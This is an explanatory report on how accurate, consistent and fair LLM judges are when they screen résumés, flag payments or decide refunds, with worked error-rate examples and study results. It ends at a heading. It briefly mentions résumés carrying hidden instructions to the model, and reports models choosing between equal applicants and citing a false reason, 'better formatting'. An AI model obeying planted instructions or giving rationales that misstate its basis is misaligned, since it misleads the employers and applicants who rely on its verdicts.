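# Reliability and error rates of LLM judges that flag or score decisions about people

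## What these judges do and how their errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a file about a person and returns a verdict, score or ranking. Employers use LLM judges to sort job applications, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and shops and insurers use them to decide refunds and insurance claims. Fraud systems have long used fixed rules and statistical models trained on past transactions, which need their input as numbers and categories. A language model can read a résumé or complaint as written and follow instructions in ordinary prose, so an organisation can set one up without collecting training data.

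### Extent of use

Figures on how many organisations use LLM judges are rough, because most surveys count AI of every kind. In December 2025 SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 39% had AI somewhere in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting, where common uses include scheduling interviews as well as reading résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much higher figure, about 90% of employers, but qualifies it with "allegedly". The paper adds that business secrecy makes it hard to learn how many employers use general-purpose models without customising them.

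*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 57% of responding firms were at least piloting AI fraud detection, including 29% that had fully deployed it. These figures include older statistical models. For its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked specifically about generative AI and found that 16% of respondents' organisations used it in their anti-fraud programmes and another 58% planned to. The survey received only 713 usable answers from more than 77,000 members. Nearly half of the users apply the technology to writing reports, so the share that lets a language model judge individual payments is presumably smaller than 16%.

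### From file to action

An LLM judge might be asked to assess any of these three files. The first is a résumé written for an experiment in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). The applicant is seeking a backend software engineering job that requires backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing, and the résumé shows all four. The second is a $900 card payment to an electronics shop at 3 a.m., in a city where the cardholder has never bought anything. The third is a refund request from a test case in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026). A customer says she received the wrong product and wants her money back on a $152.27 order. She has placed 30 orders and returned 15.

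The first step is choosing what goes into the prompt, the text the model receives. This choice limits every later step. For example, a customer's 50% return rate looks like fraud, but notes elsewhere in the file show that every return was a size exchange, so the right decision is to approve. A judge that receives only the return rate is unlikely to approve.

*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompt layout for refunds and claims. A standing instruction tells the model to apply written criteria to verified facts. The numbered criteria come next, followed by a fact sheet from the company's records and the customer's note, labeled "their own words, not a verified fact". Some desks add a retrieval step, in which software finds similar past decisions and places them next to the policy text (*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, 2026).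 A résumé is harder to divide this way because the applicant wrote all of it. The same document can contain evidence of skill, a name that hints at ethnicity, and hidden instructions to the model.

The model then writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given everything before it. It generates verdicts and scores this way too. If the prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100 and the model writes 73 for the card payment, that score can't be taken to mean that 73 in 100 such payments are fraudulent unless somebody has checked the model's scores against actual outcomes.

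The organisation also chooses the form of the answer. Roy and colleagues compared six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications marked present, absent or unclear, a choice between two applicants, and a ranking of four. Some forms let the model abstain, which usually sends the case to somebody else. Yao and colleagues asked for APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. The reason helps a reviewer, but the same model generates it, and it may not describe what drove the verdict.

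A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value at which the software advances, rejects or flags a case. Thresholds do not transfer well between models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" verdicts from its "reject" verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A résumé that scored 60 would be above the threshold for the first two models and below it for the other two. An employer that switched models but kept its old threshold would change who gets an interview, even if its hiring criteria stayed the same.

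The last step is the action, which may involve a reviewer. The bank's software may block the card at once, or it may hold the payment for an analyst. Passing a case to a further reviewer instead of closing it is called escalation. The same verdict can therefore be a suggestion in one company and a final decision in another. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells job applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a score below the threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter sees their application. The ICO also talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered and the exercise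 was not an audit, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for employers in general.

### Counting the errors

An evaluator counts errors by comparing the judge's verdict in each case with the ground truth, which is the answer used to decide whether the verdict is right. Suppose a bank has a judge check 10,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The judge flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and mistakenly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

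| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the judge flags, here 90 of 100. The other 10 are misses, or false negatives. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the judge does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity and specificity this way for language models, although it focuses on judges that grade answers to questions.

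Precision is the share of flags that deserved to be flags, and it is the number an analyst at the bank will notice. It comes to 90 of 585, about 15%. More than five of every six flagged customers did nothing wrong. The judge has not malfunctioned. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small one. As a formula:

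precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same judge's precision rises to 67% at a base rate of 10% and falls below 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of fraud than real traffic, because researchers need enough positive cases to measure performance, so precision measured on such a set will not hold at a bank. Sensitivity and specificity change less, provided that the frauds and the honest payments themselves resemble those in the test. For half of the flags to be right at a 1% base rate, this judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% instead of 5%, unless a second model first cleared some of the 495 false flags.

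Accuracy is a poor measure here. The judge is right on 9,495 payments, or 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. The judge also flags 5.85% of payments when only 1% are fraudulent, so a manager who took the flag rate as the fraud rate would overestimate fraud almost sixfold.

If the judge returns a score, the bank can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Raising the threshold spares some of the 495 honest customers but lets through some of the 90 frauds. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does and who bears it. The bank and the customer may disagree about this, since the bank often bears the loss from a missed fraud, while a false alarm leaves the customer at the till with a blocked card.

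The names of the errors can also be confusing, because "positive" means only that the case has whatever the judge is looking for. A résumé screener looks for people to advance, so a good applicant whom it rejects is a false negative. A fraud judge looks for fraud, so an honest customer whom it blocks is a false positive. Both people lose something they should have had, but the errors have opposite labels. Comparing the false positive rates of a hiring tool and a fraud tool therefore means comparing how often one advances unsuitable applicants with how often the other blocks honest customers.

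Papers do not always use "false positive" and "false negative" consistently, even for a single task. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluates about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications. In that paper, a "false positive" is a real error that the system missed, and a "false negative" is a flagged error that does not exist, the reverse of what a fraud analyst would expect. Describing the mistake is safer, such as an applicant wrongly advanced or wrongly rejected, or a refund wrongly approved or wrongly denied.

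### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing the ground truth, which was given in the payment example. In practice, evaluators get it from one of three sources, none of which is fully satisfactory.

Researchers can build test cases with a known answer. Castleman and colleagues start from a real job description and generate a résumé that meets exactly the required qualifications. They then remove some of these or add some that the employer prefers but doesn't require. A résumé with all the qualifications of another, plus a relevant extra one, should rank higher however the employer weights each skill. Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 draft requests that fail exactly one criterion, for example because a receipt is missing. They kept a case only if two other models both reached the intended answer without seeing it. Two people then checked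 a sample of 53 cases and agreed with the intended decision on all of them.

Constructed cases with a known answer leave out the hard decisions. Most real shortlists pit one applicant's longer experience against another's better degree, so neither applicant has everything the other has. Failing on constructed cases is a serious problem, but a judge that passes may still do badly on real files, and Castleman and colleagues call good results necessary but not sufficient. The supposedly known answer can also be uncertain. When Roy and colleagues showed domain experts pairs of their constructed résumés with the edits highlighted, about 80% of 186 judgments agreed with the intended order.

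Human ratings cover real files, including the awkward ones. But raters overlook things, make mistakes and have biases, and a model scored on agreement with them does better if it shares their mistakes and biases. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports a test on 11 loan applications with 13 known exceptions to the lender's policy. The model correctly marked 11 of the 13. It also correctly found exceptions that nobody had marked before, such as missing collateral. These would count as false positives if scored against the old labels. The model raised some false alarms too, and only a fresh expert review could distinguish them from the new exceptions.

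Sometimes the policy does not determine the right decision. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, tested four models under several personas, which are instructions about how to treat customers. All four denied requests significantly less often with a "very helpful" persona than with a "direct" one. When two careful employees could read the policy differently, the error rate depends partly on which reading the evaluator counts as correct.

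The third source is the later outcome, such as whether a cardholder disputes a payment or a new employee does well. Outcomes come closest to what the organisation cares about, but they arrive late and are noisy. Some frauds never come to light, some customers dispute purchases they did make, and a good hire can fail under a bad manager. If the judge turned someone away, the outcome usually never appears. Some studies use a company's past hires as the standard, but this is another set of human ratings, because it records whom the employer chose and not how they worked out.

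### Correct, repeatable and equal

A judge's accuracy is separate from its consistency, which is whether it gives the same verdict when it judges the same file again. A language model chooses its words by probability, so the same file can receive different verdicts on different runs. Roy and colleagues therefore submitted each résumé 20 times, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model pick the most probable next word every time. An inconsistent judge is unfair because an applicant's outcome depends on which run they get.

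Repeatability alone proves little, though. For the backend engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications. Its yes-or-no verdict was "shortlist" every time for both the complete and the deficient résumé, so the judge would have passed a test of consistency alone.

A judge with a good average can still be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 honest payments come from recent immigrants, and the judge flags 240 of these and 255 of the other 7,900. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but it is 12% for the immigrants and about 3% for everyone else. A judge can also treat groups equally and be inaccurate. If it picked job applicants by lottery, it would give every group the same selection rate (the share who receive the favourable verdict) but would be useless for hiring.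 Equal treatment and correctness therefore need separate measurements, and most organisations in the fraud field do not measure equal treatment. In the ACFE survey, 18% said that they test their AI models for bias or fairness.

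## Telling stronger applicants from weaker ones

An employer that uses an LLM judge on résumés needs it to rank the stronger applicant higher and ignore details irrelevant to the job. Castleman and colleagues tested both in February 2026 with their constructed résumés, which they based on 186 job advertisements in 25 categories, mostly in technology and sales.

To make unequal pairs, the researchers removed one to three required qualifications from a résumé or added one to three preferred ones. To make equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave each version a different hint of race or gender. A judge should abstain on the equal pairs.

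The full set had 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote résumés, in case a judge favoured its own writing. The researchers read 80 pairs themselves and removed four with small mistakes.

They scored each judge with two fractions:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the judge picks the better applicant ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the judge abstains ÷ all equal pairs

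In this experiment, "criterion validity" means only that the judge picked the résumé with more of the qualifications in the job advertisement. Personnel psychologists use the term more strictly, for how well a score predicts later results such as job performance.

### Picking the better résumé

The table below gives criterion validity as a percentage. The lower figure in each range comes from résumés that Claude wrote and the higher one from résumés that Gemini wrote. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it chose the weaker applicant; in the rest, it abstained.

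| Model | One difference | Two | Three | Errors that were wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |
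| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |

Most of the models were reliable when three qualifications differed and much less reliable when only one did. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs. If they are right, the first column, where only one qualification differs, matters most.

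Nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's errors were abstentions. On pairs with one difference, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing, but it chose the weaker applicant in only about 3 pairs in 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on these pairs, yet it chose the weaker applicant in more than 20 in 100. Both figures are rough because they apply each model's overall split of errors to the pairs with one difference. If abstentions go to a recruiter, Llama 3.3 70B wastes the recruiter's time, while Llama 3.1 8B turns away better applicants without anyone noticing. If the software settles abstentions at random, Llama 3.3 70B loses much of its advantage.

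Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion for staying current", and six of the nine models abstained. Many recruiters would also ignore that sentence. In another pair, one applicant had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. But the advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so an applicant without a degree could still have qualified. Models also did worse when the extra qualification appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé (66%, against 83% elsewhere), although this figure is based on only 28 cases.

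The researchers repeated the test with a small number of real résumés posted on Reddit. They edited each one to meet the job's requirements, then added or removed qualifications as before. For software engineering jobs, average criterion validity fell from 87% to 78%. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 72% to 43%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Almost all of the decline came from abstentions. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker applicant in at most about 1% of these pairs. On generated résumés, average validity was 6 percentage points lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers.

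All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models are now mainly of historical interest. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues tested four newer models by showing them four résumés at a time. The models picked the strongest résumé more often than any other, although the order of the résumés affected the result.

### Recognising equal applicants

Discriminant validity varied far more between models. On software engineering résumés, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99% of equal pairs, GPT-5 on 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 95%. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o mini, 37% for Gemma 3 12B and 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. Results did not always hold across occupations. On nurse practitioner résumés, GPT-5's rate fell to 84% and GPT-4o mini's to 46%.

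These figures mean little without the results on unequal pairs, because a judge that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity but never identify the better applicant. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but also on about a quarter of unequal ones. When a person reworded the prompt, Gemma 3 12B's abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, but its criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%.

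When models did choose between equal applicants, the reasons they gave could be false. Castleman and colleagues found outputs that said the applicants were equally qualified and then cited one applicant's "better formatting", although the two résumés had similar formatting. A recruiter who read only the explanation would probably accept it.

The researchers also checked how often these unjustified choices favored Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They indicated the group through either the name or an award or membership. With names alone, the differences were small. Models wrongly preferred White men in 10% of the relevant equal pairs and the other groups in 11% or 12%. With awards and memberships, the figures were 14% for White men, 22% for White women, 24% for Black men and 25% for Black women.

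Part of that gap may have come from the models reacting to an unusual award, and not only to the applicant's race and gender. The researchers used an "Emerging Leader Award" from a national association for professionals of each group. Such associations are common for Black professionals and for women, but an award for White men would look odd on a real résumé.

Many hiring systems do not allow abstention, so the researchers also forced the models to choose. If the models treated groups equally, each group's selection rate would be close to 0.5. Models selected White men least often and generally favoured women over men and Black applicants over White ones. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger applicant in unequal pairs but still favoured some groups over others, so that skill did not guarantee equal treatment. For a sales job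 that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias against minorities have overcorrected. Their experiment can't confirm this because it compares finished models, not versions of the same model trained with and without those efforts. One of their supporting results also looks unreliable. They report that White software engineers did better than Black ones when models could abstain, contrary to the general pattern. But in that part of their appendix, the figures for race match the figures for gender to two decimal places for all nine models, probably because of a copying error.

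### Tests on real hiring records

Real applicants are rarely as easy to compare as these pairs, so some researchers use employers' records to test whether the judge gives higher scores to the people who advanced.

The usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one applicant who reached an interview and one who did not, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge gave the first a higher score, with ties counting as half:

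AUC = P(advanced applicant scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose three applicants who advanced scored 8, 7 and 5, and two who did not scored 6 and 4. Pairing each applicant who advanced with each who did not gives six pairs. The advanced applicant has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not show how many good applicants an employer would reject at a particular threshold.

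*RecruitBench*, a student project by Sood at Stanford University, tested the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 on records from 18 jobs at startups. Recruiters had found and screened all 1,594 candidates before submitting them, and 31% got an interview. Sood held back 470 of the candidates for the test. A keyword filter like those in older applicant-tracking software reached an AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance.

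GPT-5.2 did better, particularly with more information about the job. Sood tried adding similar candidates the company had accepted and a description of the hiring manager's preferences drawn from a recorded conversation. He also ran each version on 26 invented résumés, including some stuffed with keywords or impossible achievements.

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | AUC, real candidates | AUC, invented résumés |
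|---|---|---|
| Résumé and job only | 0.620 | 0.954 |
| Plus similar accepted candidates | 0.630 | 0.938 |
| Plus hiring manager's preferences | 0.660 | 0.974 |
| Plus both | 0.685 | 0.980 |

The same model with the same instructions was nearly perfect on invented résumés but mediocre on real ones. In almost a third of pairs, even the best version gave the higher score to the candidate who did not get an interview. The invented set is very small, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

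The real task was hard partly because recruiters had already removed the obviously weak candidates. The records were also noisy because company politics and market conditions affect who gets an interview, as Sood acknowledges. No model could predict those factors from a résumé.

With 470 test candidates, each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 or 0.06 either way, so the difference between 0.620 and 0.630 means little. Sood pooled all the jobs, although the share of candidates who reached an interview ranged from 12% to 53%. Some of the pairs behind the AUC therefore compare people who applied for different jobs, which no employer has to do. Results varied widely within single jobs, and for at least one job the basic version identified none of the successful candidates at its chosen threshold.

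In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024. They counted an applicant as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Match Score, a model trained specifically on hiring data, had an AUC of 0.85.

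All four authors work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also favoured their product in some ways. Match Score had learned from past hiring decisions, while the general models received one standard prompt and no examples. The test records came from Eightfold's own data. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the ratings helped to create the outcomes they appeared to predict. A specialised model may well be better, but this study is weak evidence of how much.

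Anzenberg and colleagues also compared selection rates by race and gender, after software had removed names and contact details from the résumés. They counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection, then divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's to get the impact ratio. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. By race, the ratio was 0.957 for Match Score and ranged from 0.640 to 0.809 for the general models. GPT-4o selected men and women at almost equal rates, with a ratio of 0.997, but selected 77% of Asian applicants and 59% of Native American applicants.

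An impact ratio does not show whether these differences were errors. Applicants from different groups may have applied for different jobs or had different experience, and the ratio does not adjust for either. The constructed pairs avoid this problem because they hold qualifications equal. The ratio also compares the two most extreme groups, which exaggerates differences when some groups are small.

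These older models had higher AUCs than GPT-5.2 had in Sood's test, most likely because Eightfold's records included ordinary applicants, some of them clearly unsuitable, while Sood's candidates had already passed a recruiter's screening. An AUC measures how well a judge performs on one particular pool of people. Neither study measured how well a human recruiter would have done with the same files, so neither shows whether the models were better or worse than the people they might replace.

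### Agreement with human raters

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from GPT-4 Turbo, a model now well out of date, with human ratings of the same 736 real résumés. Four trained students rated each résumé from 1 to 5 on experience, skills, education and certifications. Their ratings closely matched those of three industry experts on a sample of 60.

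GPT-4 Turbo's ratings matched the human average much less well. The correlation was 0.57 for work experience, 0.41 for education, 0.38 for skills and 0.34 for certifications, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Many of the large disagreements came from different scoring rules. When a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, people gave a 3 for meeting the requirement and the model gave a 1. Such differences accounted for 415 of the 595 disagreements that the researchers classified. Clear mistakes by the model, such as reading a bachelor's degree requirement as a high school one, accounted for only 35. More detailed instructions and an example raised the number of exact matches on certifications from 34 to 122 out of 198, but on skills only from 42 to 57. Low agreement with people can therefore mean that the instructions didn't explain how to use the scale.

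High agreement can also be misleading. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters' recorded decisions matched labels from a small version of GPT-5.2 in 924 of 927 cases. But the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction before recording their decisions and could just confirm it. The cases were also a selected sample. The paper therefore describes the result as operational consistency, not accuracy.

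### From a better résumé to a better employee

Perfect agreement with recruiters would not prove that a judge can identify good employees, because recruiters may be poor at this themselves. *Resumes for Selection* (2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later job performance and turnover for 40 nursing applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. Its subtitle reports "little evidence of criterion validity", meaning little evidence that the ratings predicted results at work. The samples are small, but a model that copied these recruiters perfectly would predict those results no better than they did.

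Part of the difficulty is that some applicants list skills they lack. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied applicants for a junior web developer job who had completed an interview run by an AI system. About 21% listed at least one required skill on their résumés but showed no ability in it during the interview. An independent developer who reviewed a sample of the interviews agreed with 96% of the system's skill ratings. A judge that reads only the résumé cannot catch most of these false claims. This problem does not arise in a constructed pair, because every listed skill counts as real.

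Aka and colleagues also measured how much the missing information matters by using past records to predict who would pass a final interview with a human manager. For junior applicants, conventional information such as experience and a résumé score gave an AUC of 0.62, and adding the AI interview ratings raised it to 0.79. For more senior applicants, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that sells the interview system, and the study did not track applicants after hiring. Still, the result suggests that a better model working only from résumés would not fully solve the problem of screening junior applicants.

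High accuracy on constructed pairs shows that a judge can detect a missing qualification. It could predict who would be a good employee only if the qualifications were also genuine and the advertisement listed the right ones. Castleman and colleagues argue that a judge reliable on pairs could rank a whole pool of applicants, but most pairs in a real pool involve trade-offs that the constructed pairs leave out.

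Testing the prediction directly is difficult because rejected applicants leave no record of performance, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. An employer could avoid this by advancing a small random sample of applicants regardless of score and comparing their performance a year later. This would take up interview slots and some jobs, and the employer might well have switched to a newer model before the results arrived.

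## How the form of the question changes the verdict

A missing qualification can affect the score a model gives a résumé without changing the model's yes-or-no answer. Roy and colleagues measured this in the first of their two studies. They constructed résumés in the same way as Castleman and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 to write a baseline for each of 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. They then removed or added up to three qualifications to make 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés in all. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each résumé repeatedly.

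The six forms of question ask for different things, and each leaves something out.

| Format | What the model returns | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | How close the decision was |
| Grade | A category from 1 to 5 | Differences smaller than one grade |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Which qualifications produced it, and what counts as a pass |
| Checklist | Each qualification present, absent or unclear | How much each one matters |
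| Pair | The stronger applicant, or a tie | Whether either is good enough |
| Ranked list | An order of four applicants | The size of the gaps between them |

### Judging one résumé at a time

A judge's average verdict should get worse when a résumé loses a required qualification. The next table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, where this happened. The first figure in each cell is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

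| Model | Yes or no | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 / 5 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 / 12 | 13 / 14 | 11 / 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 / 2 | 6 / 10 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 / 11 | 11 / 13 | 14 / 14 |

The yes-or-no verdict was the least sensitive for every model. Part of the score's advantage comes from how falls were counted. Any fall in the average score counted, however small, so scores that varied only at random would fall in about half of the jobs, while a judge that always answered "shortlist" would show no falls. A fall in 11 of 14 jobs is therefore weaker evidence of sensitivity than it seems, but chance can't explain falls in 13 or 14 jobs for all four models when three qualifications were missing.

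MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer in every run, both when the résumé lacked three required skills and when it had three preferred extras. Its average score was 59.5 for the first version and 81.2 for the second. An employer that asked only for a yes or no would miss this gap and wrongly advance the weaker applicant.

A score has its own drawback because it depends on how much weight the model gives each qualification. Roy and colleagues estimated these weights with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of each edit. Removing SQL from the backend résumé lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 8 with MiniMax-M3 and 4 with the other two models. Removing automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 2 points, although a rise that small may be noise. GPT-OSS-120B gave SQL roughly five times as much weight as automated testing, even though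 the job advertisement listed both as required and gave no reason for such a difference.

With a checklist, the employer can apply its own rule to the entries, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a mandatory licence, but this works only if the entries are correct. All four models reliably noticed preferred qualifications that the researchers had added, but they were much less reliable at noticing that a required one was missing. Detection of missing requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so when a requirement is missing, a strict rule applied to MiniMax-M3's checklist would usually rely on a wrong entry. Some of these misses may be inferences that a recruiter would also make. For example, someone with three years of backend work has probably written some SQL, even if the résumé doesn't mention it.

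### The order of the résumés

Comparing applicants directly avoids the need for a passing score, but it introduces position bias. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker applicant was more likely to win in that order. That may be an overstatement, because the format allowed ties, which could account for some of the shortfall.

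For ranked lists, the researchers tried all 24 orders of four résumés. The strongest résumé did best when it was listed last, and did worse the closer it was to the top. With these models, an employer that lists applicants in the order they applied would favour those who applied late.

The direction of the bias varies, however. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a small advantage for applicants listed first. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested three models from 2024 and found that they favoured the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. One of these models, GPT-4o mini, often preferred the middle résumé when given three.

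The layout of the prompt may also affect the verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare pairs of news summaries, with the source article placed before or after them. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs when the article was at the top, but only 7% when it was at the bottom. If résumé judges behave the same way, moving the job advertisement from the top of the prompt to the bottom could change which applicant benefits. This might explain some of the conflicting results, but the experiment involved no résumés.

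Better models tend to be less affected by the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the positions of paired chatbot answers and found that the verdict followed the position in 32% of cases for a very small Qwen3 model and in 12–15% for several MiniMax models earlier than M3. But the hiring study found large effects, so an employer can't assume that a recent model is unaffected.

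### Why a cutoff does not transfer

Roy and colleagues chose each model's cutoff, *t*, to match its own yes-or-no verdicts as closely as possible. They measured the match by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "shortlist" verdicts with scores at or above *t* + share of "reject" verdicts with scores below *t*)

A useless cutoff gets 50% and a perfect one 100%.

| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
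|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

If an employer switches from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to MiniMax-M3 but keeps the old cutoff of 73, the fully qualified backend engineer, whose score now averages 72.0, usually fails. If the employer adopts MiniMax-M3's cutoff of 53, the applicant without the three required skills passes with 59.5. A cutoff of about 66 would separate the two, but the employer would not have found it from either model's yes-or-no verdicts.

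High balanced accuracy doesn't show that a cutoff is right, because it measures agreement with the model's own yes-or-no verdicts, not with the ground truth. Nemotron-3-Ultra's cutoff matched its verdicts most closely, but those verdicts became no less favorable for any job when one or two required qualifications were missing.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not make two models' scores comparable. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave three invented résumés to 13 versions of eight chatbots available in mid-2025. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a strong finance applicant similar scores of 92 and 95, but they gave an underqualified applicant for a senior fraud job 63 and 33. Most cutoffs would fall in this lower range, where the two models' scores were far apart.

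### Identical calls and reworded prompts

Webster's repeated runs show how much scores vary when the model, format and file stay the same. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between one score and the average of many scores for the same file, ranged from 1.8 points for DeepSeek V3 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 6.5, so an applicant whose long-run average is 3 points above the cutoff would fall below it in about a third of runs if errors follow a bell curve.

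Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation in verdicts but does not remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared repeated verdicts on 29 questions that did not concern people. Between temperature 1 and temperature 0, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. According to the paper, the remaining changes probably come from tiny rounding differences and from how a provider's servers batch requests, neither of which a customer can control.

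Switching to a different judge usually affects the verdict more than rerunning the same one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used models to rank other AI systems, including 15 pairs for which the researchers had specified an expected order. That order held for 12 pairs in every rerun of the main judge, but for only eight across every change of judge. A consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one. Webster found that, with names removed, Grok 3 gave all three of his résumés a score of 92 on every run, although recruiters had given them average scores of 76, 55 and 33.

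The evidence on wording is mixed. Castleman and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's abstentions on equal pairs more than doubled after they reworded the prompt. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' use of software tools, found that the prompt's format moved results by more than 5 percentage points for one combination of models, while temperature moved them by at most 0.6 points in a separate check. For other combinations, the effect of format was smaller or went the other way. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions twice and found no effect on the gap between Black and White applicants, but their test could have missed a change that raised or lowered everybody's score.

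### Changing only the name

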